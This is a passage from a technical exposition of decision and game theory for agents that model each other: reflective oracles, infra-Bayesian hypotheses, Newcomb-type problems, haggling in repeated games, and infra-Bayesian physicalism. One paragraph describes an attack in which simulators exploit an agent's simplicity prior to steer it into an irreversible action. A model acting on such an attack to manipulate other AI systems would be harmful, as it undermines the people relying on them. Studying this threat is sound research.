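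Leike and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all queries at once. However, some reflective oracles reveal too little to determine which programs halt.

### A class that contains its own best responders

From one player's point of view, the game and all the other players form an *environment*, which receives the player's actions and returns observations and rewards. Leike and colleagues construct the class of all environments that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can generate, which includes every computable environment. If a program sometimes fails to halt, its output probabilities add up to less than 1, and the oracle's answers determine how to assign the remaining probability.

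A Bayesian usually has to be more powerful than anything in its prior. For example, no program can compute a mixture of all computable environments, because no program can sort out which candidates halt. The oracle removes this obstacle in several steps:

1. List all the programs, and use the oracle to complete the probabilities of each one.
2. Give every program a positive weight, for example a higher weight to programs with shorter descriptions. A program with oracle access can compute the resulting mixture, so the mixture is itself in the class.
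3. Such a program can also approximate, to any precision, the expected future reward of each action under the mixture.
4. To choose between actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1, construct a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(V(α) − V(β) + 1). Ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½, and choose α if it returns 1 and β if it returns 0.

The last step is necessary because a program that compared two equal values digit by digit would never finish, whereas the oracle always answers. It identifies the better action if there is one, and if the two are equally good, it may answer at random, which leaves the player no worse off.

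The complete Bayesian player is therefore a program with access to the oracle. An environment that contains other such players is also in the class, so the player's prior gives it positive weight. Each player can model opponents that are as powerful as itself and model it in return.

### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to discover what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesians whose priors both give positive weight to the truth, yet who play matching pennies forever without knowing it. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each has a *dogmatic* prior, which gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that departing from the current pattern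 will reduce all future rewards to zero. Neither therefore ever departs from its pattern, and neither learns that the hypothesis is false.

*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The player draws an environment at random from the current posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for many rounds, and then draws again. Eventually the player acts on the hypothesis that departing from the pattern is harmless. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over their class, then for every ε greater than 0, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in any computable game with any finite number of players.

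The guarantee compares a player's policy with the best one available from its current position. A player who has already made an irreversible mistake can therefore satisfy the guarantee while earning very little. The players also typically don't learn what would have happened in situations they never reached, so their threats and promises about those situations may be far from optimal.

### What the later paper adds

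In 2016, Leike and colleagues also claimed that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge, as a consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not prove this claim or construct the class of strategies it needs. The paper also wrongly required every player to know that the others are Bayesian.

The later paper explicitly constructs the class of all strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out. One of them, ζ, *dominates* the rest, meaning that for each strategy π in the class there is a positive number *c* such that ζ gives every sequence of moves at least *c* times the probability that π gives it. A prior with a grain of truth satisfies the same inequality, so a player who uses ζ to forecast an unknown opponent can learn any strategy in the class. The best responses to this forecast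 are also in the class, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and the Bayesian players eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

That outcome seems to contradict both impossibility results. Wyeth and colleagues explain that their class lacks Nachbar's purity property. The class contains a strategy that, in round *t*, asks the oracle what the *t*-th program on the list will do, then does the opposite of the prediction. If the *t*-th program is deterministic, the strategy's move differs from the program's in round *t*, so no deterministic strategy in the class matches it in every round.

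Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. Their random changes make almost every payoff a number that no program can compute, whereas Wyeth and colleagues consider computable payoffs. The oracle can also affect the players' beliefs, because the prior includes programs that don't always halt and the oracle completes their probabilities. It can therefore adjust the players' forecasts so that heads and tails are exactly equally good, which Foster and Young showed would otherwise almost never happen.

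The solution depends heavily on the oracle. Each player starts with a prior in which the shared oracle has already settled the difficult cases in a compatible way, so the players don't reach the balanced forecasts by learning alone.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. Such an agent forecasts its future moves with a mixture like ζ, rather than planning them all, and picks the action that looks best now given that forecast. Earlier work assumed that the agent's strategy belonged to the class it used to predict itself, but didn't provide a class for which this was true. The oracle's class satisfies this assumption, so an agent can have consistent beliefs about its own code.

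### One oracle for everybody

The convergence results require all the players to use the same reflective oracle. There are many such oracles, and they can give different answers about programs that refer to each other when more than one set of answers is consistent. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and must both choose left or both choose right to pass safely. Each driver's program asks the oracle whether the other program chooses left with probability greater than ½, and chooses left if the answer is yes. An oracle can consistently answer yes to both queries or no to both. If the drivers consult different oracles, one may go left and the other right, even though each oracle's answers would be correct if both drivers used it.

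Even in a repeated game, a player may not be able to learn from such failures. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any way of assigning probabilities to sequences, however far from computable, some reflective oracle makes it computable. An opponent with a different oracle may therefore use a strategy outside the player's class. The player's prior then gives that strategy zero weight, which is the original problem again.

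Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to justify for an agent that predicts itself, since it can use the same oracle for its own code and for its environment. The assumption is also harmless if the opponents don't consult an oracle, because the class contains ordinary computable strategies whichever oracle the player uses. It matters when the players are equally powerful and model each other, which is the case the oracle was meant to handle.

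Program games have a similar difficulty. Two CliqueBots need the same text to cooperate, and the programs of Cooper and colleagues need the same random sequence. Players with reflective oracles can run completely different programs, but they must agree in advance how to resolve every loop those programs could create. Infra-Bayesianism offers another response by allowing a hypothesis to describe the opponent only partially.

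### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*. This means a program can produce a series of approximations to each answer that eventually settles on the right value, but nobody can tell from the series how close it has come.

Their procedure lists all possible queries. At stage *k* it gives each of the first *k* queries a provisional probability, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ, that the oracle returns 1. It runs each program in those queries for *k* steps and checks that the provisional answers don't violate the oracle's conditions. If they pass, it moves on to the next stage, adding one query and refining the earlier answers slightly. If no refinement passes, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. It revises each stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles.

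The computation required grows quickly. At stage 5, each of five queries has 33 possible values, which gives about 39 million combinations, although the procedure has to consider only those close to its earlier choices. Five queries are also far too few for a player whose prior ranges over every program.

Leike and colleagues see limit-computability as a sign that practical methods could follow from their result. Wyeth and colleagues say only that it makes reflective oracles at least distantly plausible as a model of how people reason about one another. The convergence theorems give no rate of convergence, and they cover only players who use the finished oracle, not players who stop the procedure early. Two players who stopped at different stages could have different provisional answers, which would put them in much the same position as the drivers with different oracles.

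### Correct beliefs and mutual defection

Even with a perfect shared oracle, these players don't cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their model treats simultaneous actions as independent given the history. The opponent therefore cooperates with the same probability *p* whether the player cooperates or defects, so defecting earns 1 + *p* more.

The rule for choosing actions gives the same result. Divide the payoffs by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let α be defection. The program that compares the actions then outputs 1 with probability

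½((1 + *p*)/5 + 1),

which is between 0.6 and 0.7. This is always above ½, so the oracle must return 1 and the player defects. The opponent does the same. Each predicts that the other will defect, and both predictions are correct. They earn 1 each, like two DefectBots, and no improvement in their priors would change this, because neither has a false belief.

Reading the opponent's code doesn't change what this kind of player does. It could ask the oracle how likely that code is to cooperate, but it would defect whatever the answer. The prior meets the requirement to include opponents who model the agent, but not the requirement to support suppositions about the agent's own output.

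If the game is repeated and the players are patient, mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. Permanent defection can be one too, so convergence to an equilibrium doesn't determine whether the players cooperate.

A program game could also replace the base game. Suppose that two designers repeatedly choose from a finite list of programs, which includes CliqueBot and DefectBot, and that their priors about each other's choices meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. The theorem then applies to the designers, and the equilibria they might approach include both submitting CliqueBot in every round, earning 3 each, and both submitting DefectBot in every round, earning 1 each.

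## Priors that leave part of the opponent's behaviour open

Players with a reflective oracle have priors that include a complete description of every possible opponent. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, does not require this. A hypothesis can describe some features of an opponent and leave the rest open, and the agent looks for a policy that does well however the open part turns out.

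In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might hypothesize that its opponent cooperates in every round after one in which the agent cooperated. This leaves open how the opponent starts and how it responds to defection. The hypothesis is true of tit for tat, of CooperateBot, and of a program that responds to each defection by running an enormous simulation of the agent and choosing its next move from the result. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round after the first against all these opponents. An agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 5 when it defects but may earn 0 in the next round, so it can count on only 2.5 on average. The agent can therefore choose well without predicting how its opponent would respond to defection.

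### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

A Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability to every observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a *convex set* of probability distributions, meaning that if two distributions are in the set, every weighted average of them is too. On AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, Kosoy gives the example of an event whose probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the values within that interval. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. Kosoy took these sets of distributions from the theory of imprecise probability and applied them to reinforcement learning.

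The agent evaluates each policy by its worst case within the set. For a hypothesis *h*, the best payoff it can guarantee is

V(*h*) = max over π of min over μ in *h* of E[U | π, μ],

where π is the agent's policy, μ is a distribution in the set, and E[U | π, μ] is the expected utility when π meets μ. If the true distribution is anywhere in *h*, an agent that follows the best policy for *h* gets at least V(*h*), because no member of the set gives it less than the minimum. The agent doesn't have to find out which member is the true one.

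An agent normally has many hypotheses, with a prior weight *w*(*h*) for each. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

Σ *w*(*h*) · min over μ in *h* of E[U | π, μ].

This makes the agent less cautious than the phrase "worst case" suggests. Suppose it assigns 95 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a game will proceed normally and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, including a meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is the same for every policy, so the hypothesis lowers all the scores equally and does not affect the choice. The agent is cautious only where its policy affects how bad the worst case is.

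### Why the agent doesn't average over the set

Filan asks Kosoy why a Bayesian couldn't just average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answers with the example of an infinite sequence of bits. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The corresponding convex set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to zeros in the even places. An average over this set is a single distribution, so it assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits as well.

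A series of bets shows how averaging over the set can lose money. Before each even bit, the agent may bet that it will be 0, winning $0.50 if it is and losing $1 if it isn't. Before each odd bit, it may bet that it will be 1, winning $1.10 or losing $1. Suppose the Bayesian's average treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The Bayesian then expects to gain 5 cents from each odd bet and accepts them all. If the odd bits are all 0, then over the first hundred bits it wins $25 on the even ones and loses $50 on the odd ones, finishing $25 down. The infra-Bayesian declines the odd bets because it would lose them in the worst case, and finishes $25 up. It was guaranteed this gain because the true sequence is in the set, but the Bayesian lost that guarantee by averaging.

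A more flexible average could learn that the odd bits are always 0. But every forecasting method fails on some sequence, such as the one in which each odd bit is the value to which the method gave the lower probability. An opponent that can run the agent's forecasting program can produce this sequence.

Kosoy also puts the point in terms of computation. An agent can only work with distributions simple enough for it to compute, and an average of such distributions is also simple enough. A Bayesian is therefore certain, before seeing any evidence, that the world has limited complexity. An infra-Bayesian assumes only that some features of the world are simple, so it can allow for the odd bits being a sequence that no program can compute.

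### Updating without changing plans

The obvious way to update a set of distributions on new evidence is to update each one separately by Bayes' rule, but Kosoy says that this isn't *dynamically consistent*. The agent may plan to take one action if it makes a certain observation, then prefer a different action after making that observation.

Suppose an observation had a probability of 50 per cent under distribution A and 1 per cent under B. If the agent rescales each distribution to sum to 1 again, it loses the information that the observation was very unlikely under B. If it doesn't rescale them, it keeps this information, but B now contributes very little expected utility, because 99 per cent of its probability was on other observations. The worst-case rule would then concentrate on B for no good reason.

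Kosoy and Appel's solution is to attach a number to each unscaled distribution, equal to the expected utility from the observations that didn't occur. The agent then finds the worst case by making the same comparison as before the observation, so it carries out its original plan. It therefore still takes into account what would have happened if the evidence had been different, which matters when somebody has predicted its policy.

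### Newcomb's problem

In *Newcomb's problem*, a very accurate predictor called Omega offers an agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. Omega fills the boxes before the agent chooses, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet agents who take one box leave with $1 million, and agents who take both leave with $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory recommends taking one.

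Kosoy treats this as a problem of realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. If the environment contains a predictor of the agent, a complete description of the environment includes a prediction of the agent's own choice, and an agent that had this prediction could do the opposite. The agent also has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself, which rules out any hypothesis that contains a full simulation of the agent.

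Almost any reasonable learning program that plays the original problem many times will learn that it earns more after taking one box, so, as Kosoy points out, ordinary reinforcement learning solves it. The same programs fail in other problems that involve a predictor. One is *counterfactual mugging*, in which Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays gains $4,950 per game on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs money, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing.

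### Supposing a policy by restricting the set

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows how to write such problems as infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The hypothesis has a branch for every policy Omega might have predicted, but it assigns no probabilities to the branches. Within a branch, the problem's rules determine the probability of each observation. If the agent's action contradicts the predicted policy, that part of the branch is logically impossible and its probability becomes zero. The theory therefore has to allow distributions whose probabilities add to less than 1.

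To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the outcomes in which it acts as π prescribes. Let *L* be a loss between 0 for the best result and 1 for the worst, and let *C*(π) be the set of outcomes compatible with π. The score of π is

max over θ in the set of Σ θ(*x*) · *L*(*x*), summed over the outcomes *x* in *C*(π),

and the agent picks the policy with the lowest score. Missing probability adds nothing to the loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible result and the worst case tends to avoid it. In Newcomb's problem, with a loss of 0 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000, the calculation is:

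| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | 0 | contradiction, counts as 0 | 0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | contradiction, counts as 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. Unlike a conditional probability, the score doesn't divide by the probability of the agent's action, so it never becomes 0/0 for an action the agent is certain not to take.

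The method also handles the story of the researcher and the scandal from Soares and Fallenstein. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a version in which a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and it won't. Setting the loss at 1 for $1 million and 0.001 for $1,000 gives these scores:

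- **Paying.** If the blackmailer predicted payment, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. If the blackmailer predicted refusal, a letter arrives only when there are termites, and paying then contradicts the prediction, so the loss is 0. The worst case is 0.01099.
- **Refusing.** If the blackmailer predicted refusal, the expected loss is 0.01. If the blackmailer predicted payment, refusing the letter contradicts the prediction, which leaves only the 1 per cent chance of termites without a letter, and the loss is again 0.01. The worst case is 0.01.

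The agent refuses. The chance of termites is 1 per cent in both branches, but the chance of a letter differs. Supposing a different policy therefore changes the prediction but not the chance of termites, as Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

The same calculation applies in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a matcher, an opponent that predicts the agent's move and copies it. If the loss is the payoff's shortfall from 5, divided by 5, then mutual cooperation has a loss of 0.4 and mutual defection 0.8. Each action contradicts one of the two possible predictions, so the worst-case loss is 0.4 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting. The agent therefore cooperates. A player with a reflective oracle would defect, because its model treats the two moves as independent.

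In these examples, somebody has already written into the hypothesis which events depend on the predicted policy and how. If such a hypothesis is in the agent's prior and the problem recurs, the agent can learn that it is useful, but the method doesn't give the agent a way to find its own algorithm inside an opponent's code.

### Pseudocausality

The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $1 million in the large box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the large box when it is full, since an agent with this policy always finds it full and earns $1 million.

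An agent's policy might be to take one box if the large one is full and both if it is empty. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both in either case, Omega leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and earns $1,000. Nothing contradicts the prediction, because Omega was wrong only about a situation that never arose. The worst case for this excellent policy is therefore $1,000, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the infra-Bayesian agent is indifferent between the two and comes to expect an empty box.

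*Pseudocausality* rules this out. A problem satisfies this condition if there is an optimal policy π* such that any other policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π* is also optimal. This means a policy can't be worse than π* merely because of what it would do in situations that never arise under it. In the transparent version, an agent that always takes both boxes never sees a full box, and it acts the same way as the optimal agent above when the box is empty. Yet it earns $999,000 less, so the problem isn't pseudocausal. The original Newcomb's problem, the termite letter and counterfactual mugging all satisfy the condition.

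For problems that satisfy pseudocausality, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a theorem about repeated play. As the agent becomes more patient, the lowest loss it can guarantee under the hypothesis approaches the lowest loss possible in the problem. Policies that are optimal for the hypothesis in this limit are also optimal for the problem. An agent that has the hypothesis in its prior and learns successfully therefore ends up with the best policy. The theorem does not guarantee the best decision in a problem the agent meets only once.

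Adding a little noise fixes the transparent version, if Omega fills the large box with probability ε even when it predicts that the agent would take both. If that prediction is false, the agent contradicts it whenever the full box appears, by taking that box alone. A false prediction therefore goes uncontradicted in each game with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the probability that it goes uncontradicted for 500 games in a row is less than 1 per cent. Over enough games, taking only the large box when it is full becomes the best policy.

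Kosoy considers pseudocausality a natural condition, because a real agent is never completely certain which problem it faces. If it saw something that should have been impossible, it ought to conclude that it was in a different problem. She does find it odd that adding the same constant to every loss can change which policy the agent prefers, which happens because the method counts a contradiction as zero loss.

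### Giving the agent a computer

These hypotheses concern what the agent does and sees. Such an agent is *Cartesian*, meaning that its model separates it from its environment and links the two only by actions and observations. A reader of source code must have beliefs about what a program outputs, and it is not obvious how a Cartesian agent could have them.

Kosoy proposes *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which the agent has a computer to experiment with. Besides acting in the outside world, the agent can choose a program to run and observe its output. A belief about a computation then becomes a belief about what the computer would display. The agent's hypotheses cover the world and the computer together, so they can relate events in the world to the output of programs.

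In the earlier example, the opponent cooperates if the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The agent can have the hypothesis that this opponent cooperates exactly when a certain program outputs an even digit. Because the hypothesis is a set of distributions, it can leave the digit open. If the agent then runs the program, it learns how the opponent will act without making any new observation of the opponent. Someone who watched only the agent's interactions with the outside world would see its beliefs change for no apparent reason.

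A hypothesis can also be that a particular computation is reliable, for example that some forecasting program reliably predicts how opponents behave. The agent can test this hypothesis and drop it if the forecasts fail. It could come to rely on logical deduction in the same way. But infra-Bayesianism doesn't require the agent to treat provable statements as certain, so we may learn little about how such an agent reasons from a theorem about its payoffs. The computer also gives answers only for programs that the agent has time to run, which may exclude an opponent that simulates the agent.

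### The payoff that an agent can guarantee

In an ordinary two-player repeated game, an infra-Bayesian agent can always fall back on the hypothesis that the opponent may do anything. The value of this hypothesis is the *maximin payoff*, the highest average payoff the agent can guarantee against any opponent. *Fixed points in mortal population games* notes that in two-player games where players may randomise, this equals the minimax payoff, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

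Guaranteeing each player its maximin payoff is nearly enough, by the folk theorem for repeated games, to put the players' payoffs in the range that equilibria can produce. Kosoy calls this way of reaching equilibrium disappointing. An agent can secure its maximin payoff by learning only the rules of the game and its own rewards. It learns nothing about how the opponent thinks, and two agents with no better hypothesis defect against each other forever.

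### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) develops an idea of Kosoy's for doing better. Each agent begins by hoping for the highest payoff that any of its hypotheses would guarantee, and lowers its demand as the opponent's behaviour refutes one hypothesis after another. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses with prior weights, and it repeats these steps:

1. It finds the hypotheses that are consistent with everything it has seen.
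2. Among these, it keeps the ones with the highest value V(*h*).
3. It draws one of them at random, in proportion to their prior weights.
4. It works out the best policy under that hypothesis.
5. It follows this policy until the opponent makes a move that the hypothesis rules out, then returns to step 1.

The agent is thus optimistic when choosing between hypotheses and pessimistic about whatever the chosen hypothesis leaves open. The two agents may have different hypotheses and priors.

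Each hypothesis is a small finite-state machine. For each state and each action of the agent, it lists the moves the opponent might make, without probabilities, so a single unlisted move by the opponent refutes it. One hypothesis, written ⊤, lists every move in every situation. Nothing can refute it, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

Every machine must also be *resettable*, meaning that the agent can always return it to its starting state. This excludes grim trigger, which responds to even one experimental defection by defecting for the rest of the game. An opponent that defects at random in a small fraction of rounds doesn't fit any specific machine either, and falls under ⊤.

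*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if the opponent's behaviour never violates some hypothesis *h* on the agent's list, a sufficiently patient agent using this procedure gets an average payoff of at least V(*h*), up to an error as small as one likes. This holds because the agent always follows a hypothesis whose value is at least V(*h*). Even if that hypothesis is false, the opponent has so far behaved as it allows, so the agent has been getting about as much as the hypothesis guarantees. The agent gets less than this mainly when a hypothesis fails or when the agent has to return a machine to its starting state, and both happen a limited number of times.

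Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. With |H| hypotheses of at most N states each, and rewards that differ by at most R, the shortfall is at most

3(1 − γ) · |H| · N² · R.

For ten hypotheses of at most five states, and rewards between 0 and 3, the bound is 2,250(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.9999 falls short by at most 0.225 per round. A second result extends the guarantee to the infinite set of all such machines by letting the agent's list of hypotheses grow as the agent becomes more patient.

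### Haggling in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The theorem covers one agent whose opponent fits one of its hypotheses. It doesn't determine what happens when two haggling agents meet, since each changes its behaviour in response to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that *Infra-Bayesian haggling* uses, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and each player gets 1 if both defect. The outcomes the paper describes fit payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for a cooperator whose opponent defects.

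Both agents start with the highest-value hypothesis, that the opponent always cooperates. Each defects, expecting 3, and sees the other defect. They then turn to hypotheses with slightly lower values. One might be that the opponent will always cooperate as long as the agent cooperates in every tenth round, which is worth (9 × 3 + 2)/10 = 2.9. Both agents still defect most of the time, so these hypotheses fail too, and the agents keep moving to hypotheses with even lower values.

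The haggling can stop only when both demands are compatible with something the two agents could actually do. The possible average payoffs form a rhombus with corners at (2, 2), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Two demands of 2.5 lie outside it, because an agent can earn 2.5 only if the other earns no more than 1. Where the agents end up depends on how quickly each lowers its demand:

| Priors | Expected behaviour | Row's and Column's payoffs |
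|---|---|---|
| The agents' priors are similar | both cooperate most of the time | close to 2, 2 |
| Row has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses | both usually cooperate, but Column sometimes defects while Row cooperates | for example 1.6, 2.2 |
| Row has far fewer ambitious hypotheses | Row's demand falls to 1 while Column's is still high | 1, 1, or less probably 1, 2.5 |

The middle row shows the result if Column exploits Row in one round out of five. In the last row, Row could earn 1 by always cooperating with a Column that defects every other round. But ⊤ also has a value of 1 and is a very simple hypothesis, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it high weight. Row will probably draw ⊤ and defect forever, and both agents then earn 1.

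### Passwords

The agents can both lower their demands to 2 and still fail to cooperate. Suppose Row adopts the hypothesis that Column will cooperate as long as Row does, while Column is still testing a more ambitious hypothesis. Column then defects, which refutes Row's hypothesis. By the time Column is ready to cooperate, Row may have given up on cooperation.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* therefore relies on many *password hypotheses*. Under each one, once the agent has played a particular sequence of moves (the password), the opponent will cooperate for as long as the agent does. The hypothesis allows any response while the agent is entering the password, so nothing can refute it until the password is complete.

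Suppose that Row's first password is defect, cooperate, defect, and Column's is defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate. Row finishes its password in round 3 and cooperates in round 4, but Column is still playing its password and defects, which refutes Row's hypothesis. Row then draws a one-move password, defect, and plays it in round 5, when Column also finishes its password. From round 6 on, both cooperate, as both hypotheses predict.

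Neither agent recognised the other's password. Each held a superstition about what would make the other cooperate, and the superstitions became true because the agents finished at the same moment. When passwords vary in length, the agents' relative timing shifts, giving them many chances to finish together. The number of possible passwords grows exponentially with their length, while the number of possible timing offsets between the agents grows much more slowly.

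### What remains a conjecture

This reasoning supports two unproven conjectures. One concerns games with a single *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the stag hunt, for example, everybody does best if all hunt the stag together. The conjecture is that if the agents give enough weight to password hypotheses of sufficiently varied lengths, the probability that they reach the Pareto-optimal outcome approaches 1 as their hypotheses are allowed more states.

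The other conjecture covers all two-player games. Since the agents have finite lists of hypotheses, they eventually settle into a repeating cycle of actions. The conjecture is that either this cycle is close to Pareto-optimal, or one agent gets only what its minimax strategy provides while the other plays a best response. The second possibility includes permanent mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so proving the conjecture wouldn't guarantee cooperation.

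The Prisoner's Dilemma has complications that the stag hunt lacks. If the agents settle on a mixture of outcomes, such as taking turns to exploit each other, they have to finish their passwords at the same time and start the cycle at matching points. By the time their demands are compatible, they may have used up many of the passwords they need. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* suggests including hypotheses that allow small deviations in the cycle, in the hope that enough of these hypotheses remain.

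With three players, the result can be bad for everyone. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their requests, in that order, are 3, 3 and 1 or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three begin by asking for 3 and lower their demands at about the same rate, so Alice and Bob settle at 2 each, although all three players would have been better off with 3, 3 and 1.

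Kosoy, who guided the work, calls the argument informal and says it still lacks a rigorously stated conjecture. It depends on one kind of learning procedure and on hypotheses without probabilities. If it could be made precise, it would have an advantage over reflective oracles, because the agents wouldn't have to agree in advance on how to resolve their predictions of each other. It could also help with the folk theorem's problem of too many equilibria, since agents whose priors favour simple hypotheses are more likely to settle on simple outcomes.

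Haggling concerns repeated games in which the players see each other's actions but not each other's code. Kosoy says the agents don't seem to learn how their opponents think, and only try things until something works. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* also considers a population in which each agent meets a new opponent every round and can inspect the opponent's internal state, including its history. Two agents that happened to start cooperating could not continue, because they would face other opponents in the next round. Reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome there would need a new idea, possibly hypotheses in which a growing share of the population is willing to cooperate.

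## Whether a physicalist account is needed

The infra-Bayesian agents described so far are Cartesian, meaning that only actions and observations link them to their environment. An opponent that reads an agent's source code has another link to it, and both programs run on physical machines. A theory of code-reading agents might therefore need to describe how an agent fits into the physical world. Kosoy and Appel developed a theory that does this, but Kosoy argued in 2022 that open-source game theory does not need it, at least at first.

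### Bridge rules

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its own observations, such as what its camera will show next. Physics describes particles and fields, so the agent can't use a physical theory without *bridge rules*, which translate the state of the universe into sensor readings and the agent's actions into physical changes. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take longer to write down than the laws of physics.

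The length matters if the agent has a *simplicity prior*, which gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its shortest description is. In the standard version, each extra bit halves the weight. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) includes Kosoy's example of a towel thrown over an AI system's camera. Every pixel goes black, which is a simple event from the agent's point of view, so the agent gives serious weight to the hypothesis that the constants of nature change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, because one camera has no special place in the laws of physics.

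Kosoy also describes an attack that exploits bridge rules. Beings in a simpler universe could simulate the agent's experiences and record them somewhere that is easy to describe. The hypothesis that the agent lives in this simulation then needs only short bridge rules. If that saves a hundred bits, the prior favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The simulators can match reality until one false prediction would lead the agent to do something irreversible.

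An ideal predictor learns its bridge rules only once, after perhaps a kilobyte's worth of mistakes, so one might think a physicalist account is unnecessary. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners may make far more mistakes. For example, an agent that has to find a password of *n* binary digits, and learns only whether each attempt was right, needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts.

### Physics and computations in one hypothesis

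In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a hypothesis describes the universe from outside, and the agent then looks for itself in that description. (Kosoy later renamed the theory formal computational realism, partly because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computations.) A hypothesis has three parts:

- a set Φ of possible physical states, which can be whole histories of the universe;
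- a set Γ of *computational universes*, each of which assigns an output to every program;
- a convex set of probability distributions over pairs, each pair consisting of one computational universe and one physical state.

In some members of Γ, the program that computes the 87,653rd digit of π outputs an even digit, and in others an odd one. An agent that hasn't computed the digit can't tell which kind is correct. The distributions link computations to physics. For instance, they may allow only pairs in which a certain screen shows the digit that the program outputs.

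The agent can obtain its own source code by quining. Its program takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. If a hypothesis implies that the universe runs this program on a history ending with the observation of a red room, then the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent can therefore test a description of the universe against its own experience without bridge rules.

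This requires a definition of "running", since a list of particles doesn't show which programs they carry out. Kosoy and Appel compare what the physical universe would be like if a program gave one output with what it would be like if the program gave another. If there would be a difference, the universe is running the program. They call the operation that makes this comparison the *bridge transform*.

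### A lamp and a program

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, a lamp is on with probability 0.8, and if it outputs 1, the lamp is on with probability 0.3. The agent knows these probabilities but assumes nothing about which number the program outputs.

Whatever the program outputs, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.3 and off with probability at least 0.2, so the two distributions overlap by 0.5. The lamp behaves as if a mechanism ignored the program half the time and lit the lamp with probability 0.6, and the other half of the time ran the program and lit the lamp exactly when the output was 0. The probability that the lamp is on is then 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for output 0 and 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 for output 1.

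The formal definition gives the same result. The bridge transform attaches to each case a set α of outputs that the physical facts leave open, which always includes the true output. The program is running if α contains only the true output, and it isn't running if α is {0, 1}, because the facts then give no information about it. A distribution belongs to the transformed hypothesis if, for every way of reassigning outputs, the original hypothesis allows what remains after we change the outputs and delete every case whose new output isn't in its α.

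Suppose the true output is 0, and let *u*(on) and *u*(off) be the probabilities that the lamp is on or off while the program isn't running.

1. Leave the output at 0. The original hypothesis then requires *u*(on) ≤ 0.8 and *u*(off) ≤ 0.2.
2. Change the output to 1. The cases in which the program was running drop out, because their α contains only 0. The others remain and must now fit output 1, so *u*(on) ≤ 0.3 and *u*(off) ≤ 0.7.
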